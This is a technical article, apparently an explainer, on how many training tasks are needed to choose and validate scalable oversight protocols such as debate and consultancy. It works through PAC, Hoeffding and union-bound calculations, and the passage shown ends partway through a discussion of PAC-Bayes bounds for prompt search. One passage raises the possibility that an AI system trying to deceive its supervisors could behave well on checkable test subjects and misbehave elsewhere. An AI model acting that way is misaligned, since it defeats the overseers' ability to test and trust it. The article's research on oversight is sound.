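# Sample complexity and generalisation of scalable oversight protocols learned from training tasks

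## What an oversight protocol is and what it means to learn one

Scalable oversight is the problem of how a weaker supervisor, usually a person, can reliably judge the work of a more capable AI system. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the goal as supervision (labels, rewards or critiques) that stays effective once models reach and pass human-level performance. Developers train today's language models partly on human ratings, which stop helping when the rater cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Several proposed remedies use AI systems to help the rater. A scalable oversight protocol fully specifies one such remedy: the AI systems' roles and prompts, the number of rounds, the judge, and the rule for reaching a verdict on a task.

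Most protocols have parts that somebody must choose or train, and the obvious way is to try them on tasks with known answers. The protocol is then used on tasks with no known answer. Sample complexity is the number of training tasks needed to find a good protocol, and generalisation is how well that protocol performs on new tasks compared with the training tasks.

### One debate on one question

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate, the protocol that has since received the most attention. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the game is zero-sum.

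Many experiments use reading comprehension because experimenters can easily make the judge weaker than the debaters by withholding the text from it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates of this kind, along with others on mathematics, logic and images, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In an invented example, a 5,000-word story ends with a captain turning her ship around, and the question is whether she does so because (A) fuel is short or (B) she wants to rescue a crewman. The debater for A quotes the engineer reporting an empty reserve tank. The debater for B quotes the captain's promise never to leave anyone behind. The debater for A then quotes a later passage in which the crewman comes back aboard before the ship turns. A software tool confirms that all three quotations appear in the story. The judge picks A. The dataset's answer, which comes from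 people who read the story, is also A, so the experimenter scores the verdict as correct. The dataset's answer plays no part in the debate, and the judge never sees it.

The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They illustrate it with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument and none of the other possible points about beaches, weather and cost. If both debaters play well, each picks the point most damaging to the other side, so the single line is evidence about all the arguments they did not make.

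Irving and colleagues also proved that debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge needs only polynomial time (roughly, computation that stays feasible as problems grow). With the same limit, a judge who checks one system's answer can settle only problems in NP, whose answers are easy to check. The theorem assumes perfect play, and Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy can exist without the debaters being able to find it. They add that earlier theorists mostly analysed the game for a known judge and left out the learning.

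Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Michael and colleagues (2023) used consultancy as a baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In the story above, a consultant arguing for B could quote the captain's promise and never mention the crewman's return, so the judge would have to think to ask about it. Experimenters commonly give the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50 per cent. Kenton and colleagues found judges more accurate under debate than under this form of consultancy, though they concede that assigning the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy a weak baseline. They also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own side, to see how far a protocol would amplify the AI system's existing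 mistakes.

### What there is to learn

The broadest choice is the design, and debate and consultancy are two options among many. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two AI systems look together for the premise behind their disagreement and either can change its answer, so the judge often has only an agreed answer to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a critic that comments on a stronger model's proposed answer instead of an advocate with an assigned side. Even within debate, the designer has to set the number of turns and decide whether the debaters choose their sides.

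The judge's prompt also affects which arguments win. Irving and colleagues, for example, suggest telling the judge that the winner is the agent "who said the most useful true thing".

The judge can be a trained model too. Since human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the human's decision and using it to judge most debates. They expected this model to need less data than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Kenton and colleagues used ordinary language models as judges. They suspected that these models had been trained on few debates, and suggested fine-tuning them (training them further) to judge debates.

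The debaters can also learn to argue through self-play, in which one model argues both sides and each side is rewarded for winning. Kenton and colleagues instead tested fixed models, and they point out that the theory predicts accurate supervision only once the debaters have converged in training on the judge's signal. Their accuracy figures are therefore indirect evidence of how debate would perform as a training method.

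All of these parts affect the verdict, so when counting errors, we treat a debate with a retrained judge as a different protocol with its own error rate.

### Error, gap and guarantee

Suppose that tasks arrive at random from some large pool. Learning theorists describe the pool by a task distribution, D, which gives the probability of each task. Write x for a task, y(x) for its trusted answer and P(x) for the verdict that protocol P reaches. The expected error of P is the chance of a wrong verdict on a fresh task:

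L(P) = Pr[P(x) ≠ y(x)], for x drawn at random from D.

The probability also covers chance inside the debate, since a language model may argue differently each time. Nobody can compute L(P) exactly without trusted answers for the whole pool. What an experimenter can compute is the error on n training tasks:

Lₙ(P) = (number of wrong verdicts on the n training tasks) / n.

The generalisation gap is the difference, L(P) − Lₙ(P).

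The meaning of an accuracy figure depends on what D contains. Jiang and colleagues, for example, restrict their setting to questions on which the two AI systems initially disagree and at least one is right. Accuracy in that setting is not accuracy on all questions, because the setting excludes every question on which both systems start with the same mistake.

Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions from each of their nine tasks. Suppose a protocol fixed in advance gets 32 of 128 questions wrong, an error of 25 per cent. The standard error is about 3.8 percentage points, so the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 17 to 33 per cent. For a protocol fixed in advance, the gap between measured and true error averages zero, but this changes when a team selects the protocol by its measured error. If the team tries twenty prompts that all have a true error of 25 per cent, and their mistakes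 are independent, the best of the twenty will show an error of about 18 per cent on the 128 questions through luck alone. The team will pick that prompt, and it will be wrong 25 per cent of the time on new tasks.

A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee puts a limit on this kind of disappointment. Suppose the team has a set of candidate protocols and a rule for picking one, Q, after seeing n training tasks. The guarantee has this form: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n tasks,

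L(Q) ≤ L(best candidate) + ε.

The error tolerance ε is how much worse the chosen protocol may be than the best candidate. The failure probability δ is the allowed chance of exceeding that tolerance because the training tasks were unrepresentative. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, if a hundred teams each drew their own n tasks and followed the same rule, on average at most one would choose a protocol more than five percentage points worse than the best available. The sample complexity is the number of training tasks n that suffices for a given ε and δ. It grows as either shrinks, and it also depends on how rich the set of candidates is.

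The guarantee holds only if the training tasks are independent draws from D and later tasks come from the same D. It also does not restrict which tasks the protocol gets wrong. A protocol with an expected error of 1 per cent would still give about 1,000 wrong verdicts in 100,000, and these could be the important ones. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists this among its open problems. Guarantees that a system will be honest in a (1 − ε) fraction of cases still allow single errors, and in a high-stakes setting one error could cause large-scale harm.

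*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a debate protocol with a worst-case guarantee. An honest debater who follows the protocol wins with overwhelming probability on each individual claim, not only on average over D, provided the claim splits into sub-claims so that small errors among them do not overturn the conclusion. The guarantee assumes that the honest debater already follows the protocol, so it does not establish how many training tasks debaters would need to learn to play that way.

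"Generalisation" has a second use in this field, in the term "weak-to-strong generalisation". In a LessWrong post, Ansh uses this term for trying to make a strong model learn the right lesson from a weak supervisor's imperfect labels, and distinguishes it from scalable oversight, which strengthens the supervisor. A protocol's generalisation gap belongs to scalable oversight because it concerns whether the verdicts stay accurate, regardless of what the supervised model learns from them.

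### Tasks, arguments, rounds and the judge's effort

"How much data does oversight need?" has several answers, because the different parts of a protocol learn from different things.

To choose a protocol, the team needs tasks with trusted answers, so that it can check whether each candidate protocol reached the right verdict. The sample size in the PAC guarantee above is the number of these tasks.

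Training a judge requires labelled arguments, and one task can supply many of them. Four debates on each of 500 tasks give 2,000 transcripts, but these carry less information than 2,000 transcripts on separate questions would. The choice of label also matters. Irving and colleagues had in mind a predictor that learns to reproduce a human's decision, and they would test it by showing the same debate to the model and the human. A predictor that passes this test perfectly would still repeat all of the human's mistakes. Labels that record whether the argument supported the true answer avoid this problem, but they again require trusted answers.

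In the model of Lechner and colleagues, debaters learn over a sequence of rounds, each a whole debate on a new task. One debater proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments, and the judge returns a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never the true answer, so they can keep learning without trusted answers for as long as somebody is available to judge. This takes up the judge's time and relies on the judge being right. The measure of success is a mistake bound, the largest number of wrong answers that the debaters can be forced to give over the whole sequence of tasks. Unlike a PAC guarantee, a mistake bound does not require the tasks to come from any distribution, and it holds even if they arrive in the worst possible order.

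The time a judge spends on each task is a separate quantity. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures it by Debate Query Complexity, the smallest number of bits that the judge must read, from the task and the transcript together, to reach the correct verdict. The paper's main technique is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates computes the answer. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate (log₂ s bits), then its claimed output and two inputs (three bits). For a circuit of a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits of a transcript that is over a million bits long.

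Any function that depends on all n of its input bits needs at least log₂ n queries, which is about 20 for an input of a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 queries are also enough, however complex the problem, but their upper bound rises with the size of the circuit under examination. For a circuit of a trillion gates it is about 43, which is still very little to read. However, their model gives the debaters unlimited computing power and involves no learning. A low query complexity makes each training task easy to judge but does not change the number of training tasks.

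### Testing a protocol before anyone needs it

All the definitions above use trusted answers, but scalable oversight is meant for tasks that lack them. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching, in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it into an experimental method. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or from anything the experts have written. In one of Bowman and colleagues' examples, people without medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts score the result.

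Bowman and colleagues describe an inner loop, in which the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they believe it performs well, and an outer loop, in which the researchers look at the experts' scores, revise the oversight technique and run the inner loop again. The outer loop fits the protocol to trusted answers, and each pass adds to the risk of fitting the peculiarities of the test tasks. Their stated aim is a technique that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, over a wide range of tasks, with no feedback from the outer loop. In learning theory terms, such a technique must have a small generalisation gap.

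Their own trial used plain conversation with an unreliable AI assistant as the protocol, and answers from existing datasets in place of experts. Five people answered 100 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and five others answered 100 questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset, with five minutes for each question. People with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. In each group the researchers excluded one participant who had outscored the assistant unaided, and so did not count as a non-expert. On MMLU, that participant scored 84 per cent unaided, against 57 for the other four. The trial shows that sandwiching experiments are workable, but with only four people left in each group, it is weak evidence about how reliable conversation is as a form of oversight.

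Later experimenters have changed who plays each role. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the reading-comprehension version, where the expert has seen the story and the non-expert, who acts as judge, has not. Kenton and colleagues replaced the human non-experts with weaker language models, which are cheaper and faster. For protocols that models cannot yet carry out, AISI recommends replacing AI systems with human participants.

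Sandwiching can only use tasks that somebody can already score, and these may differ from the tasks where oversight will matter. Ansh thinks the difference may be smaller than it looks, because people are good at checking work in some very hard subjects, largely for historical reasons. Secure cryptography, for example, may be as difficult as AI safety research, but far more work has gone into it. A protocol could be tested on cryptography with the same AI systems that will later do the safety research. However, Ansh warns that an AI system could probably tell the two subjects apart, so one trying to deceive its supervisors could behave well on cryptography and cause trouble elsewhere.

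## Choosing among a fixed list of protocols

Sandwiching gives a team tasks on which it can score a protocol. Suppose the team lists K candidates, for example fifty versions of debate that differ in the judge's prompt and the number of turns. It runs every candidate on the same n training tasks and keeps the one with the fewest wrong verdicts. The team needs only two standard results in probability to work out how many tasks are enough to choose safely this way.

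### From one protocol to fifty

Start with a single protocol P, fixed before anyone has seen the training tasks. Each verdict is either right or wrong, so the measured error Lₙ(P) is an average of n independent zeros and ones. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, limits how far such an average can stray from its expected value:

Pr[|Lₙ(P) − L(P)| ≥ ε] ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The factor of 2 covers misses in both directions. To keep this probability below δ, the team sets 2 exp(−2nε²) ≤ δ and solves for n:

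n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives 738 tasks, and the usual normal approximation gives about 385. Hoeffding's figure is higher because the inequality holds for every sample size and every distribution of scores between 0 and 1.

That calculation no longer works once the team picks a winner from fifty protocols, because the choice favours lucky scores. The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any of the K measured errors is off by ε or more is at most 2K exp(−2nε²). Setting this below δ gives

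n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

For K = 50 and ε = δ = 0.05, 1,521 tasks are enough. The union bound holds even if the protocols' mistakes are not independent, which matters because all fifty run on the same tasks and will tend to fail on the same hard ones.

With 95 per cent probability, then, all fifty measured errors are within five percentage points of the truth. Call the winner Q and the truly best protocol on the list P*. Then

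L(Q) ≤ Lₙ(Q) + ε ≤ Lₙ(P*) + ε ≤ L(P*) + 2ε.

The first and last steps follow from the accuracy of the measurements, and the middle step holds because Q had the lowest measured error. Q is therefore at most 2ε, or ten percentage points, worse than the best protocol on the list. (In the previous section's PAC guarantee, ε stood for this whole tolerance.) To reduce the tolerance to five points, the team has to halve ε, which raises the requirement to 6,081 tasks.

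Lengthening the list requires far fewer extra tasks than tightening the tolerance. Doubling the number of protocols adds about 139 tasks, and a list of 5,000 protocols needs 2,442 tasks in total. The same trusted answers can be used to score every protocol on the list. But the number of debates grows in proportion to K. Running fifty protocols on 1,521 tasks produces 76,050 debates, and a person or model has to judge each one.

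*A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (Gupta and Roughgarden, 2015) generalises this argument to problems such as choosing a solver for logic puzzles, or a rule of thumb for deciding which television stations to buy out in a spectrum auction, by trying the options on sample problems. It proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the option with the best average on the sample is within 2ε of the best available once the sample size reaches a constant times (H/ε)² × (d + ln(1/δ)). Here H is the range of the score, and d is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how varied the set of options is. For a finite list of K options, d is at most log₂ K, or about 5.6 for fifty protocols.

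Nothing in the theorem is specific to solvers, so it also applies to a list of oversight protocols. In practice, scoring a protocol differs from timing a solver because measuring a verdict's error requires a trusted answer to compare it with.

The factor H² matters when a protocol's score is more than a count of right and wrong verdicts. For example, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes scoring a protocol by how much it advantages truth-telling over deception. A score that ranges from 0 to 2 needs four times as many tasks as one from 0 to 1 for the same absolute margin.

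All these figures are for the worst case. Luck lowered the best measured error among the previous section's twenty equally good prompts by about seven points on 128 tasks, whereas the bound allows each measured error to be off by up to 16 points. The team can get an unbiased error figure for the winner by running it alone on a few hundred fresh tasks and reporting that result.

### When some protocol makes no errors

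The requirement falls sharply if at least one protocol on the list never errs. The team can then discard every candidate at its first wrong verdict and keep any survivor. A protocol with a true error above ε gets through n independent tasks without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below exp(−εn). By the union bound, the chance that any such protocol survives is at most K exp(−εn), so it is enough to have

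n ≥ (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For the same list of fifty, with ε = δ = 0.05, that is 139 tasks. The survivor's true error is at most five per cent, so the fair comparison is with the 6,081 tasks needed above for a five-point tolerance. Fewer tasks are needed here because one wrong verdict proves that a protocol is not the perfect one. When every protocol errs sometimes, the team has to compare error frequencies, and it takes many observations to detect small differences between them.

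The same split appears for infinite sets of candidates. *VC Theory Overview* (Skalse, 2023) gives the standard results, in which the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/ε when some candidate fits the truth exactly and as 1/ε² when none does.

The team cannot know in advance whether the list contains a perfect protocol, but the bound on the chance that a bad protocol gets all 139 tasks right holds either way. If a protocol gets them all right, the team can trust it to the stated degree. But every protocol on the list may fail at least one task. Even a protocol with a true error of one per cent has only about a one in four chance of getting through 139 tasks without a mistake. Judges in the published debate experiments are reported to be wrong much more often than that, so the slower rate is the realistic one for planning.

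### Telling two protocols apart

Often the list is short and the team wants to know whether one protocol beats another, for example whether debate beats consultancy by enough to justify the resources it uses. The noise in the measured difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks. The number of tasks needed for a difference Δ to exceed the noise by a fixed multiple therefore grows in proportion to 1/Δ², so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many tasks.

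Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning such comparisons. With one debate per task, it reduces to

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × V / Δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference in score on a single task. The two z values set the risks. For a five per cent chance of announcing a difference that does not exist, in either direction, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that does exist (80 per cent power), z₂ is 0.84.

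Two protocols might have accuracies near 75 per cent that differ by five points. If each runs on a separate sample of tasks, V is the sum of the two variances, 0.1875 + 0.1875 = 0.375. Each protocol then needs about 1,180 tasks, so the team has to find about 2,360 trusted answers.

When both protocols run on the same tasks, they are both right or both wrong on most of them, and those tasks don't show which protocol is better. If exactly one protocol is right on 20 per cent of tasks, a five-point gap means that the better protocol alone is right on 12.5 per cent of all tasks and the other alone on 7.5 per cent. V falls to 0.20 − 0.05² = 0.1975, and about 620 shared tasks are enough. In a typical sample of that size, exactly one protocol would be right on 124 tasks, the better one on roughly 78 and the other on roughly 46. Pairing cuts the number of trusted answers needed by almost three quarters.

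The 20 per cent figure is an assumption, but it is close to what Wang (2025) found for pairs of language models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Across many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference was about p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy, which gives 0.1875 at 75 per cent accuracy. Wang compared individual models on questions with checkable answers, so the rule is only a first guess for debates. Two protocols that differ only in the judge's prompt may agree more often.

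Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions from each dataset. With that many questions and the same 20 per cent split, the smallest difference a team could detect at 80 per cent power is about 11 points. A ranking of protocols on such samples would contain many orderings that are due to chance. Rankings of models have the same problem. In a public comparison that *evalci* (2026) re-analyses, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

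Finding the single best protocol is much harder than finding a good one. If the top two differ by one point of accuracy, separating them takes about 15,700 shared tasks. The guarantee for the list of fifty doesn't require that many because it holds whichever of the two is chosen. A team that chooses the worse one loses one point of accuracy.

Pairing can also reduce the sample for the whole list, provided that the inequality takes the variance into account. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, apply Hoeffding's inequality to paired differences. They study an algorithm that repeatedly revises the software around an AI agent (its prompts, memory and tools), using feedback from the agent's own runs. To decide whether to adopt a revision, they compare it with the current version on the same tasks. For fifty candidates and a margin of ten points, their formula gives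 1,382 tasks. This is slightly fewer than 1,521 because the formula guards against misses in one direction only. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the range of the differences, from −1 to 1, and not on how often the two versions agree.

Bernstein's inequality uses the variance. If no candidate's result differs from the best protocol's on more than 20 per cent of tasks, the inequality gives a sample size of about 370 tasks for the same ten-point tolerance. The team has to know the 20 per cent limit beforehand, or estimate it and allow for error in the estimate.

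### More tasks or more debates per task

A debate between language models can end differently each time, so a team could also reduce the noise by running several debates on each task. For a given task x, let p(x) be the chance that the protocol reaches the right verdict. Two things then make a measured accuracy vary. The team may happen to draw easy or hard tasks, and the variance of p(x) from task to task, σ²_task, measures this. The debates on those tasks may also go well or badly by chance. The average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), written σ²_run, measures that. With n tasks and m debates on each,

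variance of the measured accuracy = σ²_task/n + σ²_run/(nm).

Only the second term shrinks as m grows. Take σ²_task = 0.06 and σ²_run = 0.1275, which together make 0.1875, the variance of a single verdict at 75 per cent accuracy. A team that can afford 1,000 debates could spread them in different ways:

| Tasks | Debates per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.7 points |
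| 100 | no limit | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 points |

If the total number of debates is fixed at 1,000, it is clearly better to use new tasks than to repeat debates on the same ones. Even an unlimited number of debates on 100 tasks leaves a standard error of 2.4 points. Repeating debates may still be worthwhile if trusted answers are scarce, for example when each one takes an expert a day, because ten debates on each of 100 tasks are as informative as single debates on about 258 tasks.

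In the bound for a list of protocols, n is also the number of tasks. Wei and colleagues write that extra runs "can reduce execution noise without adding tasks." A team with 50 protocols and 100 tasks has a Hoeffding margin of 19.5 points per protocol, however often it repeats the debates. If it wrongly entered n = 1,000 because it had run 1,000 debates per protocol, it would claim a margin of 6.2 points.

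Repeating debates helps more in a paired comparison, because the difficulty of the tasks largely cancels out and most of the remaining noise comes from chance in the debates. Wang found that when two models answered the same questions, variation among repeated answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from repeated answers. It was about a sixth as large for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on software-repair tasks.

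As an example in that range, suppose two protocols have the variances given above, and their chances of success on each task have a correlation of 0.9. The choice of tasks then contributes 0.012 to the variance of the difference, and chance in the debates contributes 0.255. (These debates are more erratic than those in the 620-task example, and two runs of the same protocol would get different results on a quarter of the tasks.) To detect a five-point difference with one debate per protocol on each task, the team needs about 840 tasks. With ten debates per protocol on each task, it needs about 120. The number of debates rises from 1,680 to 2,400, but the team needs only a seventh as many trusted answers.

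Miller advises against setting the debaters' sampling temperature (which controls how random a language model's output is) to zero so that every debate on a task comes out the same. He considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At the normal temperature, the variance between questions is 1/12, and the randomness of the answers adds 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is certain to be either right or wrong on each question, and the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is still 1/4, but now repeated runs cannot reduce any of it. The change can also alter the model's average accuracy, in which case the team has measured a different protocol from the one it meant to use.

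### Conditions on the bound

The derivation requires four conditions. The tasks must be independent draws, so ten questions about one story provide less evidence than ten questions about ten stories. The debaters must stay fixed, because if they adapt to the chosen judge, the protocol is no longer the one whose error the team measured. The scoring must be correct, because a systematic mistake in the trusted answers does not average out over more tasks. The list of protocols must be complete before anyone looks at the results.

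Teams can easily break the last condition without noticing. Suppose a team tries ten prompts, reads the debates that went wrong, writes ten better prompts, and continues this way for five rounds. It has tested fifty protocols, but it wrote the last forty after seeing results on the training tasks, so some of them may do well only because they fit the quirks of those tasks. Setting K = 50 in the formula does not fix this, because the union bound assumes that all fifty protocols were fixed before the sample was seen, and here a different sample would have led the team to write different prompts.

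Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring fresh tasks in every round. The team fixes the round's candidates, draws m new tasks, and adopts a candidate only if its measured improvement over the current protocol exceeds √(2 ln(KT/δ)/m), where K is now the number of candidates per round and T the number of rounds. For ten candidates in each of five rounds and a margin of ten points, every round needs 1,382 new tasks, or 6,910 in all. Choosing from fifty prompts written at the start needs 1,382 in total. The fivefold increase gives the team a chance to learn from its mistakes between rounds. The number of tasks required becomes a pressing problem when a program searches through thousands of prompts, each based on the results of the last.

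The case is subtler when the list comes from the data. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a language-model judge that acts on its own verdict only when its uncertainty is low enough. Two thresholds control this, and the method picks the pair that lets the judge decide the most cases while keeping the risk below a limit. A conservative version corrects for this search with a union bound, dividing δ by the number of candidate pairs. But the candidate thresholds are the uncertainty values observed in the calibration data, so both the pairs and their number depend on the sample, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also reports that selection without any correction controlled the risk well in practice, which is encouraging for its own datasets, but the theorem does not cover uncorrected selection.

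### Published bounds

Four searches of the preprint literature found no bound on choosing a whole protocol (debaters, judge and decision rule together) from sampled tasks, even though the argument for a fixed list is elementary. Such a bound may still exist in a journal or on a forum. Lechner and colleagues, whose mistake bounds apply to one given protocol, also found very little earlier work on learning in debate.

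The closest result is in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, where Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) study how many judges to use from a pool of seven language models and how to combine their outputs. They use Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to show that when a panel is chosen from |C| candidates using n_V held-out labelled examples, its expected loss exceeds the best candidate's by at most a constant times √(log |C| / n_V). Their main experiments use lists of 21 and 42 candidates, and doubling the list from 21 to 42 raises this bound by only about 11 per cent.

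Zhu and colleagues also account for the labels needed to fit the candidates, which the derivation above leaves out. These must be separate from the labels used to choose among the candidates. The most flexible way to combine seven judges is a table with an entry for every pattern of outputs. If each judge answered only yes or no, the table would have 128 entries, each needing its own labelled examples. Simpler combinations, such as weighted averages, had lower error in 16 of the 20 real-data settings, though the 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero in only 11. On synthetic data where the right answer depended on six judges jointly, the table had lower error once there were enough labels to fill it. An oversight team faces the same problem if its list includes protocols with trained judges, since training those judges uses up trusted answers before the comparison begins.

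Other researchers hold the debate fixed and calibrate when the system acts on its answer. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), several language models debate a multiple-choice question, and a set of labelled questions determines how many answers to keep so that the right one is among them at a chosen rate. If one answer remains, the system acts on it, and if several remain, a person decides. Like a PAC guarantee, this guarantee holds on average over questions, not for each question separately. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) applies the union bound across the rounds of a discussion, so that the system can stop at whichever round looks reliable enough and still limit its chance of acting on a wrong answer. A team could add either method to the end of a protocol it had already chosen, but neither method helps it choose between protocols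 such as debate and consultancy.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses no sampled tasks. Several weaker overseers score each action that an AI agent proposes, and a single number, λ, sets how heavily their concerns count against the agent's own preference. After each action, λ rises if the outcome was bad and falls slightly if it was not. The long-run rate of bad outcomes then settles at or below a chosen target, even if the tasks arrive in the worst possible order. This requires a fallback, such as doing nothing, that is safe enough to meet the target, and somebody who can see after every action whether the outcome was bad. If people cannot check the work even afterwards, a team would have to choose its protocol beforehand using tasks it can score.

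Complexity theorists compare protocols by proof, which requires no training tasks. Li and colleagues show that no protocol that treats the human judge as a black box, meaning that it can request judgments but has no information about how the judge reaches them, can outperform theirs on their class of problems. A result like this can help a team decide which designs belong on the list. To find out which prompt works best with a particular judge and pair of debaters, the team still has to count wrong verdicts on a sample.

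## Searching over prompts and workflows

A search program writes each new prompt after seeing how the earlier ones scored, so a team has no list fixed in advance to which it could apply the union bound. The team can instead apply the bound to every prompt the program could have written, because that set is fixed before anyone draws a task. The bound then holds whichever of those prompts the program tries.

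### Counting every possible prompt

Suppose the program writes a judge's prompt of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000²⁰⁰ such prompts, a number with 940 digits, but the formula uses only its logarithm. With ε = δ = 0.05,

n ≥ (200 × ln 50,000 + ln 40) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 434,000.

With that many tasks, the measured error of every 200-token prompt is within five percentage points of its true error, with 95 per cent probability. Each further token requires about 2,160 more tasks. If the program writes a 200-token prompt for each of two debaters and another for the judge, it needs about 1.3 million tasks.

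Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove a bound of this kind for transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. (A "hard" prompt consists of ordinary tokens, while a "soft" one consists of learned numbers.) They count a prompt as successful on a task if the model gives the right answer at least a chosen probability. With probability 1 − δ, the success rate on N sampled tasks differs from the true rate by at most

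(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

for every prompt of up to L tokens from a vocabulary of T. The required sample therefore grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. For the 200-token example the formula gives about 7.05 million tasks, sixteen times the figure from direct counting. The proof uses a general-purpose measure of how flexible a set of candidates is, and its constants are larger.

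The lower bound is the more informative half of the result. If L is at least N(2 − ln ε)/ln T, there is some transformer and some task distribution for which, with probability 1 − ε, at least one prompt of length L has success rates on the sample and on the whole distribution that differ by at least 1 − ε. At ε = 0.05, this applies to 200-token prompts for samples of up to 433 tasks. One of those prompts would succeed on all 433 training tasks and fail on at least 95 per cent of the whole distribution.

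The proof constructs this case from a pool of tasks more than twenty times as large as the sample. It assigns every possible sample its own prompt, which serves as a code, and constructs a transformer that reads the code and solves exactly the tasks in that sample. This is possible because 200 tokens can encode about 3,120 bits, and the condition on L allows about seven bits per training task.

Both bounds grow linearly with length, so no guarantee that covers every transformer and every distribution can improve on linear growth. Yu and colleagues therefore call their bound tight "when omitting other small quantities". Those quantities matter a great deal for planning, since 433 and 434,000 differ by a factor of a thousand. Much of the difference arises because the larger figure is for an accuracy of five points and the smaller is for almost total failure. The theorem also does not show how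 badly an ordinary language model would overfit, because nobody trains one to treat prompts as codes for sets of tasks.

The same paper proves that finding the best prompt for a given set of tasks is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A practical search stops at a good prompt that may not be the best. The five-point margin still holds for that prompt, but the prompt is no longer guaranteed to be within ten points of the best one.

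A team can reduce the number of tasks it needs by restricting the search. If the program may replace at most ten tokens in a 200-token prompt written by a person, far fewer prompts are possible, and about 30,000 tasks are enough. That is still far more than most teams could collect.

### Giving likely prompts more weight

Almost all of the 50,000²⁰⁰ sequences are gibberish that no search would choose. The ordinary union bound nevertheless gives each of them an equal share of the failure probability δ. The team can instead give each prompt p a weight P(p), with weights that sum to at most 1, and let p use the share δP(p). Hoeffding's inequality then gives the margin for that prompt:

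√((ln(1/P(p)) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

Likely prompts get narrow margins and unlikely prompts get wide ones. The team must fix the weights before it sees the tasks. A natural weight for a prompt p is the probability that a language model would write it. If the model gives each token of a 200-token prompt an average probability of about one in twenty, a five-point margin requires about 121,000 tasks, which is fewer than 434,000 but still too many to be practical. The saving is more useful for short prompts.

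PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to a protocol that draws its prompt at random from a distribution Q. In a standard form,

L(Q) ≤ Lₙ(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2n)).

The distribution P is called the prior, and KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q departs from it. When Q puts all its probability on a single prompt p, this term equals ln(1/P(p)).

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, measured what such a bound is worth on a real problem. Their task was to decide whether online comments were hate speech, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. A program edited the prompt over 200 steps, and in most runs it tried to minimise the bound itself instead of the training error. They used a version of PAC-Bayes that is tighter when the training error is small:

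L(Q) ≤ Lₙ(Q) + √(2Lₙ(Q)C) + 2C, where C = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

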